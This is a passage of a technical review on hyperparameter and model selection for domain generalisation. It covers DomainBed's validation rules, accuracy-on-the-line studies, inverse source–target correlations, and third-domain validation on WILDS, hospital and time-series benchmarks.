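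Target selection raises ERM's average by about two points, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz take as a sign that better selection rules could still bring gains. But of the 13.9 points gained in total across the seven datasets, 12 come from Colored MNIST (6.5) and TerraIncognita (5.5). The other five datasets gain less than 0.4 points each on average, so on most of these benchmarks ERM has little to gain from a better choice among its 20 configurations.

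On TerraIncognita, selecting hyperparameters with target labels raises every algorithm's accuracy by 3.0 to 6.3 points. The gain is largest at one camera location, where ERM rises from 50.8% to 59.9%. The gains differ enough to change the ranking of the algorithms. Group DRO moves from seventh of nine to first, and IRM from fourth to last. Comparing accuracies obtained under different selection rules can mislead even more. Mixup reaches 52.9% with target selection, which is 0.2 points above ERM under the same rule but 5.7 points above ERM under pooled source validation.

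On Colored MNIST, the gain from target selection depends on the algorithm. DomainBed uses each of the three domains as the target in turn, so its averages include the usual target, where colour agrees with the label only 10% of the time, and two easier ones. On the usual target, ERM reaches 10.0% accuracy and IRM 10.1% under pooled source validation. Target selection raises these to 30.0% and 65.2%. On the other two targets, the algorithms differ by at most 0.4 points under target selection, so IRM's lead on the dataset comes from the usual target alone.

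That one target also determines which of the two algorithms ranks higher across the whole benchmark. IRM trails ERM by a point under pooled source validation and leads by 0.3 points under target selection. Without Colored MNIST, ERM would also lead under target selection, by about 1.8 points. MMD's leads under leave-one-domain-out validation and target selection also disappear without Colored MNIST. The results on individual datasets are a better guide than the overall average to whether an algorithm helps with natural images.

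### Leave-one-domain-out validation with two sources

ERM's average accuracy is 67.0% with pooled source validation and 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out validation, even though the latter seems closer to the real task because it scores models on domains they have not seen. Here too, most of the difference comes from Colored MNIST, which accounts for 17.8 of the 22.4 points ERM loses in total across the seven datasets.

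Colored MNIST has three domains, which leaves two for training. When leave-one-domain-out cross-validation holds out one of these, each inner model trains on a single domain, so algorithms that compare domains have nothing to compare. The variance of one loss is zero, so V-REx becomes ERM whatever its penalty weight. CORAL and MMD have no second set of features to match. IRM's penalty only requires that rescaling the model's output would not reduce the loss in that one domain, and a well-fitted colour classifier satisfies this. The rule therefore chooses a penalty weight using models on which it has little or no useful effect, then applies that weight in a final training run on two domains, where it may have a large effect.

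ERM has no penalty, but it does just as badly. When the target is the domain in which colour agrees with the label 90% of the time, the source domains have agreement rates of 80% and 10%. An inner model trained on the first source domain follows colour and scores 10% on the second. One trained on the second learns the reverse relation and scores 20% on the first. The average is 15%, while a network that has learned nothing scores about 50%. The rule therefore favours configurations or checkpoints that fail to learn. ERM's target accuracy under this rule was 46.0%, close to chance, and in the ICLR edition it was 50.0%.

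Pooled source validation works well on the same target. When the two source domains are pooled for training, their colour relations largely cancel and shape predicts the label better than colour, so ERM reaches 72.7% accuracy. On the hard target, the model selected under either rule relies on colour and reaches 10%.

The problem shrinks as the number of source domains grows. ERM loses about one point on average on the four datasets with three source domains, and 0.2 points on the two with five. This is only suggestive, because the datasets differ in other ways too, but it fits the explanation: with five source domains, an inner model still trains on four and so resembles the final one. Zaveri used three source domains on VLCS and Office-Home, where leave-one-domain-out validation had more regret than pooled source validation.

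### Does no algorithm beat ERM by more than a point?

Both editions state that no algorithm improves on ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three rules. This is correct in the July 2020 edition, where the largest lead is MMD's 0.9 points under leave-one-domain-out validation. In the ICLR edition, the claim is wrong for leave-one-domain-out validation, under which CORAL averages 65.0% and ERM 63.2%, but it holds for the other two rules. Much of CORAL's 1.8-point lead may be noise. TerraIncognita and Colored MNIST supply 7.9 of the 12.4 points that CORAL gains over ERM in total across the datasets, and ERM's accuracy at one TerraIncognita camera location had a standard error of 5.6 points.

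Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that none of the improvements over ERM is statistically significant at the 5% level. With only three repetitions, this is weak evidence that the improvements are not real. In the ICLR edition, CORAL leads ERM by 0.9 points under pooled source validation. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the published standard errors imply a standard error of about 0.32 points for this difference. The lead is then about 2.8 standard errors, almost exactly the 5% threshold for a t-test on two groups of three. However, CORAL is the best of thirteen rivals to ERM, and the best of many noisy results tends to have benefited from luck.

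CORAL's results on Office-Home are harder to attribute to chance. It beats ERM there under all three rules in both editions, by 1.1 to 1.5 points in the first and by 2.0 to 2.8 in the second. An average over seven datasets hides an advantage on one of them. The paper recommends that practitioners use ERM or CORAL.

A single entry can change considerably between editions. On TerraIncognita, under pooled source validation, MMD leads ERM by 2.1 points in the July 2020 edition but trails it by 3.9 in the ICLR edition, with its own accuracy falling from 49.3% to 42.2%. Changes to the code may have contributed, but a researcher who saw only one edition would draw the wrong conclusion from it.

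The near-ties also have a structural cause. Many of the algorithms become ERM when their penalty weight is set to zero, so with perfect selection and a large enough search they could never do worse than ERM. A rule that selects by source accuracy will often pick a configuration that behaves like ERM, because ERM directly minimises source loss. On Colored MNIST, all nine algorithms in the July 2020 edition score between 51.5% and 52.0% under pooled source validation, but between 57.6% and 70.2% under target selection. The algorithms can therefore produce quite different models, but pooled source validation selects ones with similar target accuracy. The finding that no algorithm beats ERM is thus partly a result of the selection rule.

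A fixed number of configurations puts the more complicated algorithms at a disadvantage. DomainBed draws IRM's penalty weight from 0.1 to 100,000, evenly on a logarithmic scale, so about a sixth of the draws are below 1. Of 20 configurations, only three or so come close to ERM, and those also need a suitable learning rate, batch size and weight decay. With ERM, all 20 configurations test different combinations of these settings. In the normal model with a standard deviation of 2 points and a correlation of 0.5, the best of 20 gains 1.87 points over the average configuration, and the best of three gains only 0.85. IRM could therefore look about a point worse than ERM, even though ERM is a special case of IRM.

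Something like this may have happened on DomainNet, where IRM trails ERM by 5.5 points under pooled source validation and by 5.6 under target selection. Even selecting with target labels did not yield a configuration as good as ERM, so the 20 draws probably rarely contained one. A larger search or a narrower range for the penalty weight might give a different result.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write that nobody can rigorously prove a broad negative claim, that theirs applies only to the setting they tested, and that some competing methods might beat ERM with stronger implementations. They also doubt whether the datasets are realistic, because anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect and label some. The study does establish that a new method needs to beat a well-tuned ERM under the same selection rule, and that many published gains had not met this test.

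### Later entries on the benchmark

Later papers report larger gains, under a variety of rules. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) reports that its method, POGM, beats ERM on all five datasets of natural images. It uses target selection with 20 configurations per method and three trials, so the comparison with ERM is fair in that respect. However, a deployer could not expect to get the reported accuracies, and they don't show whether POGM would still beat ERM under pooled source validation.

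*Moment Alignment* (2025) also uses target selection for its main results and puts the source-selected ones in an appendix. The paper defends this as more realistic because practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without checking it on at least a little target data. That is often true, but a team with labelled target data could also train on them, and then ERM with those extra examples would be the natural baseline. DomainBed's failed attempt with small oracle sets also weakens the argument, since a small sample may be enough to detect a useless model but far too noisy to choose among 20 good ones. To save compute, *Moment Alignment* tried only five configurations per algorithm, which reduces what target labels can contribute but also makes every method depend more on luck.

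Other entries select models using source data. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) uses pooled source validation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the EQRM method with its rivals separately under pooled source validation and target selection. *DGSAM* (2025) names its rule "leave-one-out cross-validation" but describes choosing a model by its performance on the source domains' validation sets, which is pooled source validation. ERM's July 2020 average differs by more than three points between these two rules, so a reader has to check the description and not rely on the name.

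The baseline figures can be as hard to trace as the selection rule. In *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), ERM's results on TerraIncognita are identical to those of the July 2020 edition under pooled source validation, but its PACS average of 83.8% matches neither edition. SAGM, a competing method in the same table, has 86.4% on PACS, which is 2.6 points above the table's ERM figure but only 0.7 above the July 2020 figure of 85.7%. The 1.9-point difference between the two baselines is larger than the difference most algorithms make here.

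Gains can also depend on how much of the network is trained. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports average improvements of 2.1 to 4.2 points on PACS, VLCS and Office-Home for its method, SaCRL, with most of the network frozen. Under that restriction, ERM reaches only 62.2% on PACS, over 20 points less than in DomainBed. With the whole network trained and photos as the target, SaCRL scored 95.0%, ERM 95.1% and IRM 95.2%. Photos are the easiest target in PACS and leave little room for improvement, so this result is weak evidence about the harder targets, but an advantage over fully trained ERM has yet to be shown.

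Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, followed the first recommendation more directly and proposed a new selection rule. They prove that the smallest achievable discrepancy between source and target features can only stay the same or grow as one demands a lower source loss. Choosing the model with the lowest source loss may therefore favour features that differ between domains. Their rule minimises a weighted sum on source validation data,

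0.8 × classification loss + 0.2 × discrepancy between domains,

where the discrepancy is the same measure that the MMD algorithm uses. For each configuration, they consider only checkpoints between the 5th and 50th percentiles of validation loss, which excludes the very lowest losses as well as the high ones.

They compared this rule with pooled source validation on twelve DomainBed algorithms, with 20 configurations each. The rule chose a better model for seven of the twelve on PACS, eight on VLCS and nine on the hard target of Colored MNIST. On PACS, however, the losses were larger than the gains, so the average over the twelve algorithms fell by 0.4 points. On VLCS the average rose by 0.5 points. On Colored MNIST the best result was 15.6%, for V-REx, far below the 50% expected from random guessing.

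The theorem concerns only discrepancy, so it does not guarantee that a model with less discrepancy will be more accurate on the target. The rule also has its own hyperparameters, including a weight that must be chosen without target labels. Lyu and colleagues set this weight to 0.2 by judgement and report that values from 0.1 to 0.3 perform similarly, but they expect the best value to vary between datasets and have no automatic way to find it.

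## Large model comparisons that test whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Pooled source validation worked well on most DomainBed datasets, but on the hard Colored MNIST target it chose models with about 10% accuracy. It works when models that are more accurate on the source are also more accurate on the target. Several groups have tested whether this holds by training hundreds or thousands of models and comparing their source and target accuracies.

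### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. For each pair of source and target datasets, they trained the models independently on the source data, varying the architecture, training-set size, optimiser and random seed. They then plotted each model as a point showing its accuracy on held-out source data and on target data.

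Both axes use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The scale stretches the range near 100%, so a straight line can continue there. If a line has slope 1 and runs 0.5 below the diagonal, models with 80%, 90% and 99% accuracy on the source have 63%, 78% and 97% on the target, so they all lose accuracy but stay in the same order.

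On many datasets the points lay close to such a rising line, a pattern now known as accuracy on the line. These are some of the results, where R² is the share of the variation in target accuracy that the line explains:

| Source data | Target data | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photos, ten classes) | CIFAR-10.2, new photos collected in a similar way | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photos from another collection | 0.991 | 949 |
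| CIFAR-10 | The same test photos with artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet (a large photo collection) | ImageNet-V2, new photos collected in a similar way | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, accuracy in the worst region | 0.984 | 162 |
| Camera-trap photos, pretrained models | Photos from new camera traps | 0.881 | 66 |
| Camera-trap photos, models trained from scratch | Photos from new camera traps | 0.536 | 63 |

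Miller and colleagues also varied the hyperparameters separately. For models trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on CIFAR-10.2, changing the model size, regularisation, optimiser settings or number of training steps moved the models along the same line relating source and target accuracy, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same on four other pairs of datasets, including the satellite images. In such cases the configuration with the best source accuracy also has the best or nearly the best target accuracy, so target labels would add little.

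These R² values cover a much wider range of models than a developer usually chooses from. If the candidates' source accuracies, on the probit scale, had only a fifth of the spread in the study, and the scatter around the line stayed the same, the correlation would fall from 0.99 to 0.84 for the satellite images and from 0.94 to 0.48 for the pretrained camera-trap models. Source validation would still help, but far less than it does across the study's full range of models.

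The pattern also has exceptions. On the Camelyon17 hospital slides, models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the new one. Miller and colleagues still found this variation after averaging each model over ten training runs, and strong data augmentation only reduced it. They also found a weaker relation between source and target accuracy when they added Gaussian noise to the CIFAR-10 photos, and when they split the camera-trap data differently. On the camera-trap data, pretrained models follow a different line from models trained from scratch. A developer who compares the two kinds by source accuracy could therefore choose wrongly, even though target accuracy rises with source accuracy along both lines.

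### Inverse correlation

Among models with 95% source accuracy on Camelyon17, source validation amounts to picking at random. It does worse than that if higher source accuracy goes with lower target accuracy. In a large study of fine-tuned image models, Wenzel and colleagues reported that they "did not observe any trade-off between accuracy and robustness". Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, did find such trade-offs, and argued that earlier studies had missed them because of how they sampled models. (ID and OOD stand for in-distribution and out-of-distribution, here source and target.)

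They started with ten networks that the creators of Camelyon17-WILDS had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only each network's last layer, a linear classifier, with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM models. Among models built on the same network, target accuracy usually fell as source accuracy rose. The number of epochs produced most of this pattern, while the retraining seeds made little difference. The source accuracies were so close together that the trend was sometimes visible only in enlarged plots.

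To cover a wider range of models, Teney and colleagues trained 24 classifiers at a time with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. As source accuracy increased across these classifiers, target accuracy first rose and then fell. This fall is the clearest evidence of a trade-off between source and target accuracy, but it comes partly from classifiers that nobody would train for practical use.

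Their tests on five other datasets used ordinary training methods, with ten seeds each, and recorded accuracy after every epoch. The results varied:

- When models sorted research abstracts by subject and the target came from a different period, the epoch with the best source accuracy was clearly not the one with the best target accuracy.
- Waterbirds, an artificial dataset that reverses the relation between birds and backgrounds in the target, showed a similar trade-off.
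- On online comments that models classified as toxic or harmless, the trade-off was pronounced when the whole language model was trained, but minimal when only a linear classifier was.
- For yearbook portraits, the relation was mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models.
- For hospital readmissions, it was mostly positive, and selecting on the target would have gained very little.

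### How a spurious feature bends the line

A small calculation with the hospital example can produce all of these patterns. Let y be +1 for tumour slides and −1 for the others, with both equally common. A model has two measurements of each slide, the tissue structure a × y + noise and the stain b × y + noise, where the noise terms are independent and standard normal. It predicts a tumour if tissue + w × stain is positive, so w is the weight it puts on the spurious feature. Its accuracy is

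Φ( (a + wb) / √(1 + w²) ).

Let a = 1 everywhere and b = 1 at the training hospitals. The table shows the accuracy there and at three possible new hospitals with different values of b:

| Weight on stain, w | Training hospitals, b = 1 | New hospital, b = 0.75 | New hospital, b = 0.25 | New hospital, b = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| 0.25 | 88.7% | 87.5% | 84.9% | 80.2% |
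| 0.5 | 91.0% | 89.1% | 84.3% | 74.9% |
| 0.75 | 91.9% | 89.4% | 82.9% | 69.1% |
| 1 | 92.1% | 89.2% | 81.2% | 63.8% |

Accuracy rises with w until w equals b, then falls. Choosing w by source validation gives w = 1. This choice loses 0.2 points of accuracy if the stain is slightly less informative at the new hospital, 3.7 points if it is much less informative, and 20.3 points if its relation to the diagnosis reverses. With b = 0.25, target accuracy rises and then falls, as it did among Teney and colleagues' more varied classifiers.

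The same formula can produce accuracy on the line. Suppose the models share one value of w but differ in a, because some measure the tissue better than others. On the probit scale, each model's target accuracy is lower than its source accuracy by w(1 − b)/√(1 + w²), where b is the value at the new hospital. This difference does not depend on a, so the models lie exactly on a line with slope 1, even if the stain's relation to the diagnosis reverses. A comparison of models that differ mainly in overall quality can therefore show a perfect line even when source validation picks the wrong configuration among models that differ in w.

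Teney and colleagues prove a similar result for linear regression. In their model, the spurious feature equals the label plus noise, and only the amount of noise changes between source and target. If it changes enough, adding the feature lowers the source loss and raises the target loss.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels can have a similar effect when the data has many nuisance features, which have nothing to do with the true label. A model can fit the wrong labels by giving weight to these features, which may do little harm on source data but a lot once the features shift. Colored MNIST has both wrong labels and a spurious feature.

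### Why source-selected models hide the inversion

In the column for b = −0.5, raising w from 0.75 to 1 changes source accuracy by 0.2 points and target accuracy by 5.3. With 400 validation slides, the standard error of a source accuracy near 92% is 1.4 points. If a study keeps only models with near-top source accuracy, their points form a vertical band and noise hides the downward slope.

Teney and colleagues demonstrated this with their own data. They kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and put all ten starting networks in one plot. The points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had found, with no sign of the inverse relation.

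They criticise two other studies for the same reason. Angarano and colleagues concluded that modern network architectures improve robustness more than domain generalisation methods do, but they used pooled source validation and trained for a fixed, large number of epochs. This design could not detect a method that gains target accuracy by giving up some source accuracy. Lynch and colleagues reported no correlation between source and target accuracy on a new benchmark, but they had tuned every method to 98–99% source accuracy, so their results covered only "a thin vertical slice" of the plot of target against source accuracy.

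The objection applies to DomainBed's source-selected results too. Its target-selected results avoid part of the problem, because oracle selection allowed models with mediocre source accuracy to be chosen. But it used only the last checkpoint of each run, and much of the inversion that Teney and colleagues found was between epochs of the same run.

### Misspecified benchmarks

A benchmark may show accuracy on the line because spurious features rarely do harm. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) propose another explanation, that the benchmark's target data lack the kind of shift that would reveal the harm. They call a benchmark misspecified if a model can use every correlation in the source data and still do well on the target.

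They derive a necessary and sufficient condition for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (2024), gives a similar condition in words, requiring the spurious correlation to reverse in the target or become weak enough relative to the noise. In the hospital example, b must be negative or well below 1. Accuracy on the line disappears when the condition holds.

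Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will score well on images from another hospital if most diagnosed patients there also have tubes, but it will fail on undiagnosed patients, for whom a diagnosis is most useful.

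Salaudeen and colleagues tested datasets from DomainBed and WILDS and found that most showed accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from an overlapping group, identifies several of them. It reports correlations between source and target accuracy of 0.81 on PACS with sketches as the target and 0.89 on one TerraIncognita location, as well as positive correlations on VLCS, the toxic comments dataset and Camelyon17.

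On Camelyon17, whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy depends heavily on which models one trains. Miller and colleagues found a weak relation between the two, and Teney and colleagues found a partly inverse one. In the hospital calculation, models that differ only in how well they measure the tissue have source and target accuracies that lie on a line, however the stain changes. A line is therefore good evidence of misspecification only if the models also differ in how much they rely on spurious features.

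If the diagnosis is right, the near-ties that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found on DomainBed are weak evidence about how the algorithms would perform where a spurious feature reverses. At the new hospital with b = 0.75, a method that ignored the stain would score 84.1%, while ERM, which uses every feature that helps on the source, would score 89.2%. On a benchmark that tested only at this hospital, removing the spurious feature would look like a failure. At the hospital with b = −0.5, the method that ignored the stain would still score 84.1%, but ERM would score 63.8%.

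### Subsets where the relation inverts

Source and target accuracy can also be positively correlated over the whole target set but negatively correlated on part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues developed OODSelect to look for such parts. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which target examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect searches for the subset of a given size on which accuracy has the most negative correlation with source accuracy. The researchers ran the search on some of the models and measured the correlation on others.

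These are the largest subsets they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower:

| Dataset | Target examples | Examples in subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Toxic comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| TerraIncognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
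| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

On the chest X-rays, the correlation was 0.86 over the whole target set and −0.60 on the subset. Both can be true only if the more accurate models do much better on the remaining 23%, because a model that is one point worse on the subset has to be more than 3.3 points better on the rest to come out ahead overall. Models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with certain conditions, including some that affect the lining of the lungs.

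A search for inversion can be expected to find some, because any example that a weaker model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong can go into an inverted subset. The 6% on PACS is therefore weak evidence, but 77% is stronger. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the correlation was close to zero on the examples that models most often got wrong, so neither taking a subset nor difficulty alone explains the inversion. On the X-rays, the inversion also remained, at a different strength, when the search and the test used different families of networks. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, Salaudeen and colleagues claim only that the positive correlation "can be" an artefact of aggregation, whereas they had said in an earlier abstract that it often is.

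These subsets are a reason to doubt source validation only if the deployer cares about the patients in them as well as average accuracy. In that case, source validation may pick the wrong model. The deployer can't use the subsets to choose a better one, because finding them requires target labels, and choosing a configuration by its accuracy on them would be another form of target selection.

### How common inversions are

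It may be rare for natural shifts to invert the relation between source and target accuracy. Miller and colleagues found clear linear relations on satellite and camera-trap images, which come from real applications, and Wenzel and colleagues saw no inversion in a large study. Mania and Sra attribute such linear relations to most benchmark shifts being mild and to stronger models seldom missing examples that weaker ones get right. Even in the tests by Teney and colleagues, two of the five additional datasets had a mostly positive relation, and one of the other three was designed to reverse its spurious feature. They accept that the frequency of inversions is hard to estimate.

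Under natural shifts, higher source accuracy sometimes goes with lower target accuracy, as on Camelyon17 and the research abstracts, but the existing comparisons cannot establish how often this happens. Some of them could not have detected such an inversion, and the benchmarks are not a random sample of the places where people use models.

A developer may not need an exact rate. Suppose the new hospital has either b = 0.75 or b = −0.5. The configuration that source validation picks is 5.1 points more accurate than one that ignores the stain if b = 0.75, and 20.3 points less accurate if b = −0.5. Its expected accuracy is higher as long as the probability of a reversal (b = −0.5) is below 20%. A developer who must avoid the worst outcome would ignore the stain even if that probability were much lower.

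Unlabelled target data can provide some evidence about whether source accuracy predicts target accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measures how often pairs of models agree in their predictions, and compares the rates on source and target data. This requires no labels. When source and target accuracy are linearly related across models, source and target agreement tend to be linearly related too, with a similar slope. A developer who finds no linear relationship in the agreement rates therefore has a reason to distrust source validation.

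## WILDS and hospital data, where a third domain is used for validation

A developer who distrusts source validation and has no target labels may still have labelled data from a third domain. They can keep that domain out of training and choose the configuration that is most accurate on it. This method assumes that the shift from the source domains to the third domain resembles the shift to the target.

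The hospital calculation from the previous section gives an idea of how closely the third hospital must resemble the target. In that calculation, validation sets w, the weight on the stain, equal to b, the strength of the stain's relation to the diagnosis at the validation hospital. Source validation picks w = 1, while a third hospital with b = 0.25 leads to w = 0.25. If the relation reverses at the target (b = −0.5), w = 0.25 gives 80.2% accuracy and w = 1 gives 63.8%. If the relation weakens only a little (b = 0.75), w = 0.25 gives 87.5% and w = 1 gives 89.2%. The two choices are equally accurate when the target's b is about 0.57. The third hospital need not match the target, but it should differ from the training hospitals in the same direction as the target does, and not by much more.

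### How WILDS divides its data

Third-domain validation is the default rule in WILDS. For most of its datasets, Koh and colleagues supply an in-distribution validation set from the source domains and an out-of-distribution one from elsewhere, and they select only on the second. Camelyon17 has five hospitals: three for training, a fourth for out-of-distribution validation and a fifth for the final test. In iWildCam, models identify animal species in photos from 323 camera traps, which Koh and colleagues divided at random:

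| Set | Cameras | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 243 | 129,809 |
| Out-of-distribution validation | 32 others | 14,961 |
| Out-of-distribution test | 48 others | 42,791 |
| In-distribution validation | Training cameras, different days | 7,314 |
| In-distribution test | Training cameras, different days | 8,154 |

The cameras were randomly assigned to the training, validation and test sets, so the validation cameras differ from the training cameras in the same way as the test cameras do, on average, and the assumption behind the rule holds by design. It may not hold for Camelyon17, because the validation hospital may differ from the three training hospitals in ways that the test hospital does not. For the satellite images, the validation shift is probably of the same kind as the target shift but smaller, because the training images date from before 2013, the validation images from 2013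 to 2015 and the test images from 2016 onwards.

Even on iWildCam, a model's score on the validation cameras is a poor estimate of its score on the test cameras. The main metric is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and then averages across species, so rare species count as much as common ones. ERM's macro F1 fell from 37.4 on the validation cameras to 31.0 on the test cameras, while its accuracy rose from 62.7% to 71.6%. The two sets differ in which species they contain and in their share of empty photos.

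Only the ranking matters for selection, and it was more consistent across the two sets of cameras. Koh and colleagues tried five training methods, which ranked in the same order on both sets except that ERM and CORAL swapped first and second place. The in-distribution validation set gave the same ranking as the out-of-distribution one, so validating on new cameras would not have changed the choice of method.

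### Selecting on a fourth hospital

For each configuration, Koh and colleagues keep the epoch with the best score on the out-of-distribution validation set, and then choose the configuration whose best epoch scores highest. They also tuned ERM on the in-distribution set for comparison. These are the results on the target, with standard deviations across training runs in brackets:

| Dataset and measure | Chosen on source domains | Chosen on a third domain |
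|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, macro F1 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17, accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| Poverty maps, correlation with surveyed wealth | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile user | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
| Code completion, accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

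Validating on the third domain never gave worse results, but it made a difference of more than about a point only on Camelyon17. Results there vary so much with the random seed that Koh and colleagues averaged ten runs instead of their usual three. If the runs under the two rules were independent, the 4.5-point gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is suggestive at best.

The variation matters just as much for comparisons between methods. With a standard deviation of 6.4 points, the difference between two single runs of the same method has a standard deviation of 9 points. For averages of three runs it is still 5.2 points, so a researcher could easily find a five-point "improvement" between two identical methods. In the WILDS results, ERM scores 70.3%, Group DRO 68.4%, IRM 64.2% and CORAL 59.5%, and only CORAL's deficit is clearly larger than the noise. The comparison also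 slightly favours ERM, because Koh and colleagues chose most hyperparameters with ERM and reused them for the other methods. They then tuned only the penalty weight, from three values for CORAL and four for IRM.

Selecting models on data from the fourth hospital lowered ERM's accuracy at the training hospitals from 98.7% to 93.2%, and the standard deviation there rose from 0.1 to 5.2 points. Evidently, some models selected this way would have been rejected by source validation. This is consistent with Teney and colleagues' finding that source and target accuracy are partly inversely related on the same dataset.

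The large variation between seeds on Camelyon17, and therefore how much model selection matters, also depends on the training setup. Ye and colleagues selected on a third hospital too, but they started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used different data augmentation. Their ERM reached 94.7% with a standard error of 0.1 points, and all but one of their sixteen algorithms scored between 93.5% and 95.5%.

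In DomainBed, pooled source validation had done better than validation on unseen domains. Koh and colleagues suggest that the results differ because WILDS datasets tend to have more domains, because DomainBed's domains can be very different from each other (cartoons and photos, for instance), and because the procedures differ slightly. One procedural difference that seems important is that leave-one-domain-out validation scores models trained on fewer domains than the final model, while WILDS validation scores the models that will be used.

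### Intensive care and chest X-rays

The same two rules gave a less favourable result on medical data. Zhang and colleagues, whose clinical study had criticised test-environment tuning on Colored MNIST, compared eight algorithms under pooled source validation and under selection on a separate validation domain. They used two collections of data:

- **Intensive care.** Models predict from the first 48 hours of a stay whether a patient will die in hospital. Three US regions supply the training data and the South is the target. The validation domain consists of 1,846 patients from hospitals with no recorded region.
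- **Chest X-rays.** Models detect eight conditions together, or pneumonia alone. Each of four public datasets is a domain, with two for training, one for validation and one for testing. The test dataset, PadChest, is the only one from outside the United States.

For each algorithm, they drew ten random configurations, selected one, and repeated the whole search five times. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

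Selecting hyperparameters on the validation domain did not improve results on the unmodified data. ERM's AUROC fell from 0.879 to 0.871 on intensive care, from 0.862 to 0.845 on the eight X-ray conditions and from 0.718 to 0.697 on pneumonia. Across all eight algorithms and three tasks, selecting this way gave the lower average in 19 of 24 comparisons. The differences average just under 0.01 and most are smaller than the variation between repetitions, so they are only weak evidence that the rule does harm.

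The intensive-care task may have had no distribution shift for the rule to correct. A model trained on patients from the South reached an AUROC of only 0.852 there, less than ERM trained on the other regions, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that the South is probably not out of distribution. The validation domain is also small, with about 234 deaths, so an AUROC near 0.87 has a standard error of roughly 0.015, while the eight algorithms differ by only 0.023 on the target under source selection. With the X-rays, the rule's assumption is more likely the problem, because a shift from two American datasets to a third may not resemble the shift to a hospital abroad.

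Zhang and colleagues then added artificial shifts to the intensive-care data. In one version, they gave every patient record an extra feature, a copy of the outcome with some values flipped. The flip probabilities are 0, 0.1 and 0.2 in the training regions, 0.5 in the validation domain and 0.9 in the target, so the feature is very useful in training, useless in validation and misleading in the target. Under source selection, ERM scored 0.305, well below chance, and the best of the other seven algorithms scored 0.400. Under selection on the validation domain, ERM scored 0.678 and the best of the others 0.733. Changing the selection rule raised ERM's score by 0.373, while switching from ERM to another algorithm under the same rule gained at most 0.095.

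As Zhang and colleagues say, this result is to be expected because they deliberately placed the validation domain between source and target. It is good evidence that the rule works when its assumption holds, but it doesn't show how often real hospitals satisfy that assumption. The rule could also choose only among the models that training had produced. ERM trained without the extra feature scored 0.871, so even the best selected model was far below what was possible.

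Ye and colleagues built a validation domain in the same way for NICO, a set of photos of animals and vehicles. The background predicts the class correctly for 98% of photos in one training domain, 95% in the other, 50% in the validation domain and 10% in the target. With 400 validation photos, an accuracy estimate of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 points, which is small enough to reject a model that relies on backgrounds but too large to separate models that differ by a point or two.

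### A compromise for time series

Third-domain validation needs a domain that isn't used for training or testing, and many datasets have only a few domains. *WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) collects ten time-series datasets for out-of-distribution tests, seven of them from real applications. In one of these seven, models classify sleep stages from brain recordings made with five different machines, and ERM lost 12.3 points on the new machine. Another has three domains, each from a different research group, and ERM lost 9.3 points on the new group's data.

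WOODS has a compromise rule that uses source validation to pick the checkpoint within each training run, then target accuracy to choose between configurations. Like DomainBed's oracle, this rule still selects the final model using target labels and limits their use to one query per configuration, but unlike the oracle, it allows early stopping.

The compromise can also fail even though it uses target labels. Spurious-Fourier, one of the artificial datasets, is a version of Colored MNIST made of one-dimensional signals. A low frequency replaces colour and a high frequency replaces shape, and each agrees with the label as often as the feature it replaces. ERM scored 9.8% on the target, about what a model using only the low frequency would score.

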